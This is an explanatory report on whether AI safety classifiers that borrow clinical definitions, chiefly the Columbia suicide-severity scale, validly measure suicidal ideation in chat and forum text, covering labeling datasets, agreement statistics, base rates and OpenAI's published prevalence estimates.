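# Construct Validity of AI Safety Classifiers That Use Clinical and Legal Definitions

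## What a safety classifier measures, and what construct validity asks of it

A safety classifier is a program that takes text from a conversation with an AI system and returns a score for some category of concern, such as suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's own life), grooming or threats of violence. Companies that run chatbots use these scores to decide whether to show a crisis line, refuse a request, or bring in a parent or the police. Many of the categories come from psychiatry, psychology and criminal law, where a clinician, an assessor or a court applied the definition to a particular person after asking questions and looking at records. Whether such a definition still works on chat text is a question of construct validity, an idea from psychological testing. A construct is a state or kind of act, such as suicidal ideation, that people can't observe directly and must infer from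 signs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

Many safety classifiers are small models trained for a single job. In December 2025, Anthropic described its suicide and self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. Developers can instead give a large general-purpose model a written description of the category and ask it whether the content fits. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists both classifiers and "reasoning models" among the tools the company uses to find worrying activity.

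Gating is any use of a classifier's output to change what an AI system or its operator does. In the mildest form, Claude.ai shows a banner with links to helplines and the chatbot continues the conversation. A flag can also change which model answers. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sent parts of conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and in August 2026 Anthropic said that when a biology classifier fires, its Fable 5 model passes the request to Opus 5, which has weaker biology skills. Anthropic blocks some other requests outright. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations and may then ban the user, alert the parents of a teenager who shows possible signs of acute distress, or notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026)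 announced in May that adults can also name a friend or relative whom the company may alert after human review.

### Six steps from a definition to an action

A borrowed definition was written for a clinical interview, a risk assessment or a court, and a developer reuses it as a classifier's category. The process has six steps: source definition, codebook, labels, trained model, threshold and action, such as showing a banner or making a phone call. Operationalization is the part of this process that turns the definition into something people can label and score. Suicidal ideation is a useful example because its meaning can shift at every step.

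The source definition often comes from an interview instrument such as the Columbia scale, in which an assessor asks a person set questions. Developers choose whether suicidal ideation includes a passing wish not to wake up or only thoughts of a method. If they copy just one sentence from the manual, they omit its instructions for asking the questions and scoring the answers.

The next step is the codebook, the written rules that people or models use to assign labels. These rules have to describe text rather than a person, so the interview question "has the patient thought about suicide?" becomes a rule such as "the message expresses thoughts of suicide". The codebook also sets the unit of analysis, which is the message, conversation, account or person that receives the label. The choice of unit can affect the label. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a conversation can look benign on its own and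 worrying next to an earlier one.

A codebook can also widen the category. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm covers users who may be expressing such thoughts themselves, users who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide. This breadth is sensible for a banner showing a helpline number, since a novelist loses very little by seeing it, but it means the number of flags can't be treated as the number of suicidal users.

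Clinicians, crowdworkers, people who have had suicidal thoughts themselves, and language models that stand in for them may all read the same message differently when they apply the codebook. Some studies don't use a codebook at all. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) describes studies that infer a diagnosis from membership of a depression forum or from the sentence "I have depression". These are proxy labels, which researchers take from something easy to collect in place of an assessment. The paper notes that even people's own reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with the findings of a semi-structured diagnostic interview. Later readers need the label provenance to tell such cases apart. This is the record of who assigned a label, from what material, under which rules and for what purpose.

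Training fits the model to the labels, whether or not they are accurate. If the positive examples all came from a support forum and the negative ones from elsewhere, a model can score well by recognizing the forum's style of writing. A prompted model skips this training and uses the description in its prompt as a codebook. Its interpretation of a word like "imminent" then depends on its earlier training, which nobody designed for this category.

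A classifier typically outputs a number, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes who counts as a case, even though the definition stays the same. There is often no natural threshold, because most mental health constructs vary by degree, according to the research that Shani and Stade review, and people often move above and below diagnostic thresholds from week to week.

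The action that a score triggers can change after the classifier is built. A company that designed a score to decide when to show a banner could later use the same score to decide when to notify parents. The labels and the model would be the same, but the score would have to support a much stronger claim.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning practitioners appear to go straight from a broad idea to a measuring instrument, with little explicit definition in between. They adapt a four-level scheme from political science: the background concept (a loose family of meanings), the systematized concept (an explicit definition that ties the idea to observable signs), the instruments (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules) and the measurements themselves.

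Their expanded version, *Position* (2025), works through the case of text that demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups, then searches the research literature for linguistic patterns, such as equating a group to an animal or a disease. It decides to count each pattern and add up the counts, and only then writes guidelines for annotators. Separating these steps lets outsiders challenge the list of patterns without studying a scoring script. A disabled person can object, for example, that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". When a borrowed definition was written for answers in an interview, someone still has to say which features of a chat message correspond to those answers. The temptation to skip this work is probably stronger than usual, because the definition already looks explicit.

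### Construct validity in its own literature

The term "construct validity" dates from the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, worked the idea out in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Their problem was that for many psychological attributes, no outside fact settles who has the attribute.

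"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a hypothetical test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the claim is only that X predicts sweating, the coefficient and a description of the experiment are enough. If the claim is that X measures proneness to anxiety, the investigator needs more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. In the example, scores on X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They show almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Confidence that X measures proneness to anxiety grows as the pattern of correlations, including the near-zero ones, fits what the theory of anxiety predicts.

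The main evidence for many text classifiers is still how well they predict labels that humans assigned. Low, Mair and colleagues (2024), in *Text Psychometrics*, point out that language-processing studies in psychology mainly report this kind of evidence. They argue that researchers would never publish a questionnaire with so little validation, and they call the double standard a "psychometric bias".

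Writers on validity divide up the evidence in different ways, but four kinds recur.

| Kind of validity | What the evidence has to show | Example for a suicidal-ideation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The measure covers the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else | The codebook includes indirect wishes to die as well as explicit plans |
| Convergent | Scores agree with validated measures of the same construct | Users with high scores also report ideation in a clinical interview |
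| Discriminant | Scores stay apart from measures of different constructs | Grief or a crime novel does not raise the score by itself |
| Criterion | Scores match an outside outcome or judgment, at the same time or later | High scores predict which users seek emergency care within a month |

Cronbach and Meehl warned against trusting criterion evidence too far, even though it looks the most solid of the four. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as compulsively rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A researcher who checks a new test against that rating is comparing one fallible sample of behavior with another. In classifier work, the reference standard (the best available judgment of the true state) is often a clinician's reading of a transcript, and it deserves the same suspicion.

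Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) identifies two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow, as when a classifier catches "I want to kill myself" but misses "they'd be better off without me". Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the score, such as slang, dialect or an interest in horror fiction. Messick wrote that both threats occur in every assessment. He defined a score broadly enough to include any coding or summary of observed behavior, so his definition covers a classifier's output.

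Messick also brought consequences into validity, but he distinguished harms caused by bad measurement from harms that follow a correct one. Suppose a company alerts a father because his daughter wrote a short story about a suicide. The harm comes from a bad measurement, and whoever validates the classifier has to deal with it. Suppose instead that the daughter was suicidal, the flag was correct, and the father reacted with rage. Messick would treat that harm as a problem of social policy, which better measurement cannot fix. He did not want "consequential validity" to become a separate type of validity, although Wallach and colleagues now list it as one of their seven lenses for examining a measure. They disagree mostly about how to categorize consequences, since both want someone to examine what happens after the flag.

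*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this literature to computing. One of its cases is software that selects American patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they had the model predict future costs. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access. In one model analyzed by other researchers, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. A model that predicts forum membership very accurately has the same problem if the operator wants to identify suicidal thoughts.

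Jacobs and Wallach caution that convergent evidence can mislead. Two risk scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crimes will agree with each other, even if neither measures crime well. Two suicide classifiers trained on data from the same forum would agree for a similar reason.

More recent work applies the same tests to language models that grade text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's categories to examine models as judges. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians and an automated judge rated how safely chatbots behaved in simulated conversations involving suicide risk. The clinicians were generally consistent with one another, and where the judge's ratings differed from theirs, the judge was usually stricter about what it rated as safe. This is decent criterion evidence for rating chatbots in simulations, but not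 for detecting suicidal ideation in real users.

### Why validity belongs to a use

A classifier that receives the sentence "I just want to disappear" has only those words and any surrounding text to go on. An interviewer can ask whether the speaker wants to die or wants a break from work. She may know that he attempted suicide last spring, or that he often talks this way. As Cronbach and Meehl noted, a psychiatrist also takes in voice and posture. The interviewer then acts on her own conclusion, and she may learn at the next appointment that it was wrong.

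The evidence behind a clinical definition is about that whole procedure. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and inferring a state of mind from a chat message differs from inferring it from an interview answer. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, a set of recommendations for medical educators, states that validity evidence does not "travel" with a tool, so each new population, context and use of the scores requires fresh evidence.

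This can happen even when the wording stays the same. The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire for use in primary care. Shani and Stade report that in specialist mental health clinics its specificity is low, and so is the share of its positive results that are correct. Moving from an interview to a chat log is a much larger change than moving from a doctor's office to a psychiatric clinic.

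Like a clinical interviewer, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, and Anthropic's tests of long conversations check whether Claude does so. Low and colleagues argue that free text describes nuances and extremes in more detail than rating scales do, and a chat history may cover months. A text-based measure could therefore be good, conceivably better than a short interview for some purposes, but it would still be a new measure. A user may stop answering frankly after learning that a frank answer leads to a message to his mother, and studies of clinical interviews can't show how often that happens.

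Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) concerns this step from score to use, and his method offers a way to find where such a case fails. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes it, the method is to state the whole chain of inferences from observed score to decision, then examine the evidence for it. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical teachers, sets out four links in the chain. For a notice to a parent, they would be roughly as follows.

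1. Scoring: the message received the label that the codebook requires.
2. Generalization: other labelers, and other messages by the same teenager, would lead to the same result.
3. Extrapolation: what the teenager typed reflects her actual state.
4. Implications: telling a parent is a sound response to that state.

Most of the evidence tends to be for the items at the top of this list. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026), which evaluates a checklist for surgical staff who set up an operating robot, reports good support for scoring and much less for implications. It concludes that the checklist is fit for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them. Similarly, the evidence for a safety classifier could be good enough to justify showing a banner but not calling the police. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its trusted-contact notices,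 which it says "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", and it has people review each notice before sending it.

### Accuracy measures and the base rate

Before anyone can test a classifier against labels, the labelers have to agree with one another. Kappa measures their agreement after a correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

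A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance matters a great deal for rare categories. Suppose two people label 1,000 messages and each marks 50 as suicidal, but only 25 of those messages are the same. They agree on 950 messages, or 95%. But two people who each marked 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is only 0.47. A high kappa shows that labelers apply the rules in the same way, but the rules themselves may still be bad.

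Three further measures compare the classifier with the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Anyone who acts on a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the state is.

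Imagine a classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a state that is present in 1 conversation in 1,000. Over 100,000 conversations the results look like this:

| | State present | State absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 1,098 flags, 99 are correct, or about 9%, even though the classifier misses almost nobody who is in the state it is meant to detect. On a test set with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, the same error rates would give a precision of 99%. Unless the count is corrected for error, the flag rate also overstates how common the state is by a factor of eleven.

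Raising specificity to 99.9% brings the positive predictive value to about 50%. Human review of the original flags also helps. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 90% of the false ones, 89 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones remain, so 47% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, which is optimistic when both work from the same text. The calculation also treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but specificity can be poor in a new setting, as it was for the PHQ-9.

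Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the sixth step, the action taken on a flag. If the action is to show a banner with a helpline number, ten people who don't need the number will see it for each person who might, and many operators would accept that. If every flag went to the police, officers would visit ten people by mistake for each correct visit.

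## Suicidal ideation: from the Columbia interview scale to labeled Reddit posts

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, is an interview that assesses whether a person has had suicidal thoughts, how serious they were and whether the person has acted on them. Researchers at Columbia and two other American universities developed it because clinicians used different words for the same behavior, which made it hard to compare rates across studies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later adopted its definitions, as did several groups that label online posts for suicide research.

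### The interview

Posner, Brent and colleagues (2009), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, define five levels of ideation and give the interviewer a question for each.

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2 | Thoughts of ending their life, with no method, intent or plan |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method, but no worked-out plan and no intent to act |
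| 4 | Thoughts with some intent to act, but no specific plan |
| 5 | A plan, at least partly worked out, and some intent to carry it out |

Clinicians call level 1 passive ideation. The scale's names for levels 2 to 5 all contain the word "active". Someone who has some intention of acting belongs at level 4, even if she has not worked out how. Someone who has thought of a method but is sure she would never use it belongs at level 3.

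The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions. If both answers are no, the interview moves on to behavior. A yes to the second question leads to questions 3, 4 and 5. A yes to either of the first two also leads to questions about the most severe thoughts: how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can stop them, what has held the person back, and whether the aim was to end pain or to get a reaction from others. Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), a short screening version, omits those questions about the most severe thoughts but keeps the rule for skipping questions 3 to 5.

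Each ideation question covers two periods, the time in life when the person felt most suicidal and the past month. A person can therefore be at level 5 for the worst point and have no ideation in the past month. The developers included the worst point because earlier research suggested it may predict suicide better than current ideation does. Another version, for repeat appointments, covers the time since the last visit.

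A separate section of the scale covers behavior over the person's lifetime and the past three months. The interviewer asks about actual attempts, attempts interrupted by someone or something else, attempts the person broke off, and preparation. Self-injury without any wish to die goes in a separate box. Preparation includes writing a suicide note, so a text can be evidence of behavior. Under this definition, a chatbot user who drafts a goodbye letter may already have gone beyond ideation.

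Posner and colleagues intend the scale for people trained to use it, and they call the printed questions "suggested probes". The finding depends on the interviewer's judgment. An interviewer may use information from relatives and medical records, and may infer that someone meant to die, even if the person denies it, when the circumstances leave no other plausible explanation.

### How the developers tested it

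In 2011 the developers published results from three studies, none of which had been designed to test the scale. The first followed 124 adolescents with a suicide attempt or interrupted attempt in the previous 90 days. The second was a drug trial with 312 depressed adolescents that excluded anyone the investigators considered a suicide risk. The third enrolled 237 adults who came to emergency departments for psychiatric reasons.

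The convergent evidence for ideation was decent but uneven. Among the adolescents with a recent attempt, the severity level correlated 0.80 with the suicide item on a self-report depression questionnaire and 0.52 with an older interview scale for suicidal ideation. In the drug trial, it correlated only 0.36 with a self-report ideation questionnaire. The developers attributed the weaker results to differences in what the scales cover. Only about 5.5% of the patients in the trial reported any ideation at the start, which probably also lowered the correlation. The discriminant evidence suggests that severity measures something more specific than depression, since it correlated only weakly or moderately with fatigue, sleep and appetite problems.

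The results for behavior were stronger. In the first study, a panel of suicide experts judged written accounts of possible attempts without knowing the original classifications. Compared with the panel's judgments, the C-SSRS had 100% sensitivity and 96% specificity for actual and interrupted attempts. These percentages are based on few events, since only 15 patients in that study made an attempt of any kind, including attempts they broke off themselves.

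The developers also examined whether ideation level predicted later suicide attempts. Patients whose worst ideation had included some intent to act (levels 4 and 5) had 3.3 times the odds of an attempt during follow-up compared with patients at lower levels. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 10.45, so the true difference could be very small or very large. The older ideation scale did not predict attempts in the same patients. All of them had recently made an attempt or had one interrupted, so the finding may not hold for people with no such history.

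In many of the comparisons, the same interviewer administered both scales, which tends to raise agreement. The developers asked for replication in community samples. A comment on their study, *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, called the study an important first step and said that results from the scale are only as good as the evidence for it in each new patient population. *Psychometric Reevaluation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2016) still described the literature on the scale's properties as limited, although the scale was already becoming the "gold standard" for assessing risk.

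None of the developers' three studies tested whether anyone can assign a level by reading what a person wrote to somebody else.

### An invented post and the questions it leaves open

Suppose that someone writes this on a forum:

> Can't sleep again. Everyone would be fine without me, probably better. Last year I had it all worked out and then I didn't do it. I just want this to stop. My sister gets here Saturday so I should clean up.

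Most readers would worry about this person. Assigning a level is much harder.

| Part of the interview | What the post offers | What an interviewer would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | "I just want this to stop" | Does "this" mean life, the insomnia or a bad month? |
| 2. Thoughts of suicide | Implied for last year | Have the thoughts come back in the past month? |
| 3. Method | Implied for last year | Is the person thinking about a method now? |
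| 4. Intent | Nothing about the present | Is there any intention of acting? |
| 5. Plan with intent | A plan last year | Did the person mean to carry it out, and does any of it remain? |
| Intensity | "Again", about sleep | How often do the thoughts come, and what has held the person back? |
| Behavior | "Then I didn't do it" | Did the person take any step before stopping? |

The post is compatible with every past-month answer from no ideation to level 5. For the lifetime column, level 5 is plausible if the person intended to act last year, and level 3 if not. If the person had started to carry out the plan, the interviewer would also record an aborted attempt. The cleaning could be ordinary housework before a visit or a way of putting their affairs in order. The sister might be a reason to stay alive, but the post doesn't make this clear.

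An interviewer could clear up most of this in a few minutes, but a labeler has to fill in the missing answers or leave them blank. The approach varies widely across text datasets.

### Labels from the forum itself

The easiest method is to infer suicidal ideation from where a post appeared. In *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum on Reddit, as their data on suicidal ideation. They sorted the posts by themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden.

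Researchers looked outside the clinic because scales such as the C-SSRS often depend on what people are willing to report, and people may hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of being hospitalized against their will. Someone writing under a pseudonym has less to fear, which is an advantage over an interview, but pseudonymity doesn't help a researcher identify which posters have suicidal thoughts.

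Some people who post on r/SuicideWatch clearly don't have suicidal ideation. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) quotes the forum's description of itself, which also invites people who are "worried about someone who may be at risk". For *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums*, two psychiatrists read 175 posts from the forum and judged that 150 of them, or 86%, came from people with suicidal ideation. Their kappa was 0.74 before they settled their disagreements. The other 25 posts included questions about a suicidal friend and messages from people who had once had suicidal thoughts but no longer wanted to die.

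The 86% probably overstates the accuracy of the proxy label, because the proxy was part of the labeling rule. The psychiatrists counted a post with no suicidal language as suicidal if it showed strong depression and a likely risk of suicide, because they treated posting on r/SuicideWatch as an implicit sign. Under this rule, the invented post might count as suicidal on r/SuicideWatch but not on a forum about insomnia.

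*Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* (Chancellor, Sumner and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study in which Ernala and colleagues compared proxy labels for schizophrenia taken from earlier work. They found that models trained on those labels had poor external validity when tested on data from patients with verified schizophrenia.

This can happen when a model learns to distinguish people who discuss a condition online from people who don't, since many patients never discuss it there. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2019, but one trained on the same labels could learn the same wrong distinction, perhaps more accurately. The result doesn't establish how large the loss would be for suicidal ideation, which people disclose differently from a psychotic illness.

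### Crowd workers and clinicians as labelers

Shing and colleagues used human judgments as labels instead of forum membership. They drew a random sample from 11,129 Reddit users who had posted in r/SuicideWatch. Crowd workers labeled 865 users, and four experts in suicide assessment labeled 245 of the same people. The labels were no, low, moderate or severe risk of a suicide attempt. These categories do not come from the C-SSRS, and they forecast what a user might do, whereas a level of ideation describes what someone has been thinking.

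The experts agreed well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure interpreted much like kappa) of 0.81. The two experts who had detailed instructions reached 0.84, and the two who had only the category descriptions and their own training reached 0.77, so detailed instructions seem to help even specialists. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.55.

Crowd workers and experts gave the same label to only 123 of the 245 users. The crowd rated 96 users as severe, and the experts agreed on 34 of them, a positive predictive value of 35%. The experts rated 44 users as severe in total, so the crowd's sensitivity was 77%. Shing and colleagues consider overestimates the better kind of error when a person will review the flags. That seems right for review, but a model trained on such labels will also learn to overestimate risk.

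The experts saw no evidence of risk in 36 of the 245 users (15%). The two psychiatrists judged a similar share of posts, 14%, to be nonsuicidal, but they were answering a different question.

The labelers could not question the users. They read each user's posts in r/SuicideWatch, an average of one or two per user in the set the experts labeled. Under their instructions, they could also never lower a rating, so a user who announced an intention to die stayed at severe risk even after writing that they had decided against it. This rule resembles the lifetime column of the C-SSRS, but a C-SSRS interviewer also fills in a column for the past month. Nobody interviewed the users afterwards, so the experts may have agreed with one another and still been wrong about some users.

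In 2019, four practicing psychiatrists followed the C-SSRS guidelines to label 500 Reddit users, drawn from a pool of 2,181 who had discussed or implied suicidal ideation, behavior or attempts. Agreement was 0.79 between pairs of psychiatrists and 0.73 for the whole group. The five labels covered increasing severity, including ideation, behavior and attempt, with a separate category for supportive users, who were on the forum to help others.

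The supportive category covers posts from worried friends. This problem hardly arises in an interview, where the interviewer knows whom the questions are about. The rest of the scheme changes the C-SSRS considerably. It uses one ideation label for both a passing wish not to wake up and a plan with intent. It also ranks behavior above ideation on a single scale, although the developers of the C-SSRS deliberately separated the two. The invented post would be hard to label under this scheme because the labeler would need to know whether the writer had taken any step last year.

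In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) moved further from the interview by applying the scale's terms to posts on a Dutch support forum for people aged 12 to 18. They began with posts that users had tagged with labels such as "suicidal thoughts". Two annotators studied the C-SSRS guidelines and labeled 100 posts, with a kappa of 0.66. They discussed their disagreements, and one of them labeled the rest alone. Of 707 tagged posts, 138 did not express suicidal ideation or behavior, so the users' own tags would have been wrong about one time in five.

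The team then trained a classifier on these labels, together with 1,300 posts that had no suicide-related tags or phrases, and ran it on more than 37,000 posts. They counted a user as suicidal if the classifier flagged at least one of their posts. A second model used people's earlier posts to predict which users would get that label. It found 71% of them, and about one in ten of its flags was correct. The second model therefore predicts a future flag from the first classifier. That flag approximates one annotator's reading of a post, which was used in place of an interview.

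Blum and colleagues also tried putting the C-SSRS guidelines in a language model's prompt. With English prompts and no additional training, the model did no better overall with the guidelines than with a short task description, and it found slightly fewer of the positive posts (31% versus 34%). The model was small and often refused to answer, so a current one might make better use of the guidelines. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a classifier measures what the C-SSRS measures just because its prompt contains the scale's definitions.

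### Recording circumstances as well as risk

Chancellor and colleagues thought a single risk label discards too much information. Public health workers also look for risk factors, such as a job loss, and protective factors, such as a supportive family. A team of two public health experts and two computer scientists wrote a codebook for both, starting from the categories American officials use to record violent deaths. They tested it on a few posts at a time, rewrote unclear items, and then had two raters independently label 20 posts, plus 20 more for the borderline items.

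Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works better than kappa when labels are rare, was above 0.6 for every item except explicit mentions of mental health problems other than suicidality, where it was 0.57. The raters then labeled 100 posts each. Of these 200 posts, 82% mentioned at least one risk factor, 64% at least one protective factor, and nearly half some form of social support.

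This partly closes one gap, because it captures some of what a C-SSRS interviewer learns by asking what has held a person back. A rater could now record the sister's visit in the invented post, if the rater took it as support. But raters can only record what people volunteer. They could not tell the writer's age in about half of the posts, or gender in 57%.

The scheme also does not measure ideation itself. Chancellor and colleagues took posting in r/SuicideWatch as a sign of suicidal thoughts, after removing posts written on behalf of someone else or about bereavement. The removed posts made up only about 1% of their sample of 1,000. In 11 of the 200 labeled posts, the raters found no risk or protective factors, mostly because the posts were very short. In one of these, a single line long, the writer described the calm that follows a final decision to go ahead. The raters could record almost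 nothing about this post using the codebook, although it may have been the most urgent in the sample.

### Marking past and current risk

*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing time window by marking each crisis as ongoing or past. The dataset has 600 Reddit posts for testing and 420 for development. Psychologists and a clinical social worker labeled the posts for seven kinds of crisis, including passive and active suicidal ideation. They counted only the writer's own experiences, so worry about a suicidal friend does not qualify, and they left out a label when the evidence was unclear.

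The time marking is an improvement, but it has had very little testing for ideation. The test set contains 131 labels for ongoing ideation and only 15 for past ideation. In the last round of double labeling, on 60 posts, kappa was 1.00 for ongoing active ideation, 0.92 for ongoing passive ideation, and about zero for past ideation. The figure for past active ideation is exactly what would result if one labeler had used the label once and the other never. The labelers agreed about nearly every post, but there were too few cases of past ideation to show whether they could recognize it consistently. After this round, one clinician labeled each post.

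Byun and colleagues also divide passive from active ideation differently than the C-SSRS does. They describe their passive category as levels 1 to 3 of the scale and their active category as levels 4 and 5, although levels 2 and 3 are active on the C-SSRS. Their written definition of active ideation then includes any mention of a method, the defining feature of level 3. A level 3 post could therefore be labeled passive or active, depending on which part of the definition the labeler follows.

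In one of the difficult cases from Byun and colleagues, an 18-year-old with nowhere to live wrote about not knowing whether they would go through with suicide, because of what it would do to their girlfriend. The clinicians labeled the ideation passive because the post mentioned no method or plan. GPT-5 labeled it active, which Byun and colleagues count as an error. On the C-SSRS, however, some intent without a plan is level 4, which is active ideation. An interviewer would ask about intent in question 4, but the clinicians could not question the person who wrote the post.

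On ongoing active ideation, GPT-5 reached a sensitivity of 91% and a precision of 89% against the clinicians' labels. Only 186 of the 600 posts showed no crisis, so precision would be far lower in ordinary conversations, where crises are rarer. A psychologist also rechecked 131 labels because they differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This will have caught some human mistakes, but mistakes that the clinicians and the models shared were less likely to be noticed. The roughly 4,000 posts that Byun and colleagues offer for training were labeled by a majority vote of three language models, without clinicians.

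### Conversations in which someone could ask

The invented post is hard to label mainly because nobody replies to it. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis helpline where people up to the age of 25 chat with a counselor. Three raters with extensive C-SSRS training labeled whole sessions independently, then agreed on a final rating for each. Of the datasets here, this is the closest to the original interview, because a counselor could ask about a plan and the answer would be in the transcript.

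The raters used three categories, including "suicidal ideation" for levels 1 and 2 and "advanced suicidal engagement" for everything from thoughts of a method to an actual attempt. Thomas and colleagues chose this boundary because they see thinking about lethal means as the start of the transition to behavior. The choice is defensible, but it excludes three of the scale's five levels of ideation from the "ideation" category. A person at level 3 is in the more serious group at krisenchat but, going by the stated levels, in the less serious group in CRADLE Bench. Scores from classifiers trained on the two datasets therefore can't be compared without checking the codebooks.

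Their model identified nonsuicidal sessions with a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 97%. The selection of sessions made this easier, because the researchers had left out sessions that were too short to assess and had replaced comparison-group sessions with clearer ones if the originals contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. The model was worse at telling the two suicidal categories apart, the distinction that would matter most to a helpline deciding whom to help first. Its sensitivity was 65% for ideation and 72% for advanced engagement.

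The test set also repeated sessions from the rarer categories to make all three categories equally common. The precision figures therefore don't apply to the helpline's normal traffic, and Thomas and colleagues say the model needs recalibration before anyone uses it in practice. The counselors' job was to help the young person, and they didn't have to complete a C-SSRS interview. When a counselor never asked about intent, the raters had to infer it from the text, as the people labeling Reddit posts had done.

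## OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional reliance

OpenAI has applied categories like these to far more people than any research dataset covers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, of psychosis or mania, and of emotional attachment to the chatbot. Its main purpose was to report that ChatGPT's answers in such conversations had improved, and most of its evidence concerns those answers.

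### The estimates and the taxonomies behind them

| Category | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15%: explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.05%: explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%: possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.01%: the same |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15%: potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%: the same |

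The share of users with suicidal signs, 0.15%, covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, which is close to levels 4 and 5 of the Columbia scale. The share of messages also covers implicit signs and ideation without intent. Someone who writes that they wish they wouldn't wake up could therefore add to the share of messages but not to the share of users. This means the 0.15% doesn't measure how many users have suicidal thoughts of any kind. The three shares of users also can't be added together, because some people show signs of more than one problem.

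OpenAI describes a five-step process. It maps the types of harm, then measures them using evaluations, real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety review its definitions and policies. The company then retrains the model or changes the product, and measures again. As part of this process, it writes "taxonomies", detailed guides that describe both the properties of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad responses to it look like.

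OpenAI summarized each taxonomy in a sentence or two and did not publish its labeling rules. Outsiders can't tell whether the estimates include someone writing a novel or worried about a friend, or whether one flagged message is enough to count a user. The expert review is some evidence of content validity, but it is hard to weigh without the rules the experts saw.

OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially", but it doesn't seem to have replaced them. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, put weekly users at more than 900 million and announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimates of how many users are affected. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenage users. The figures in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, are about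 time spent on ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break.

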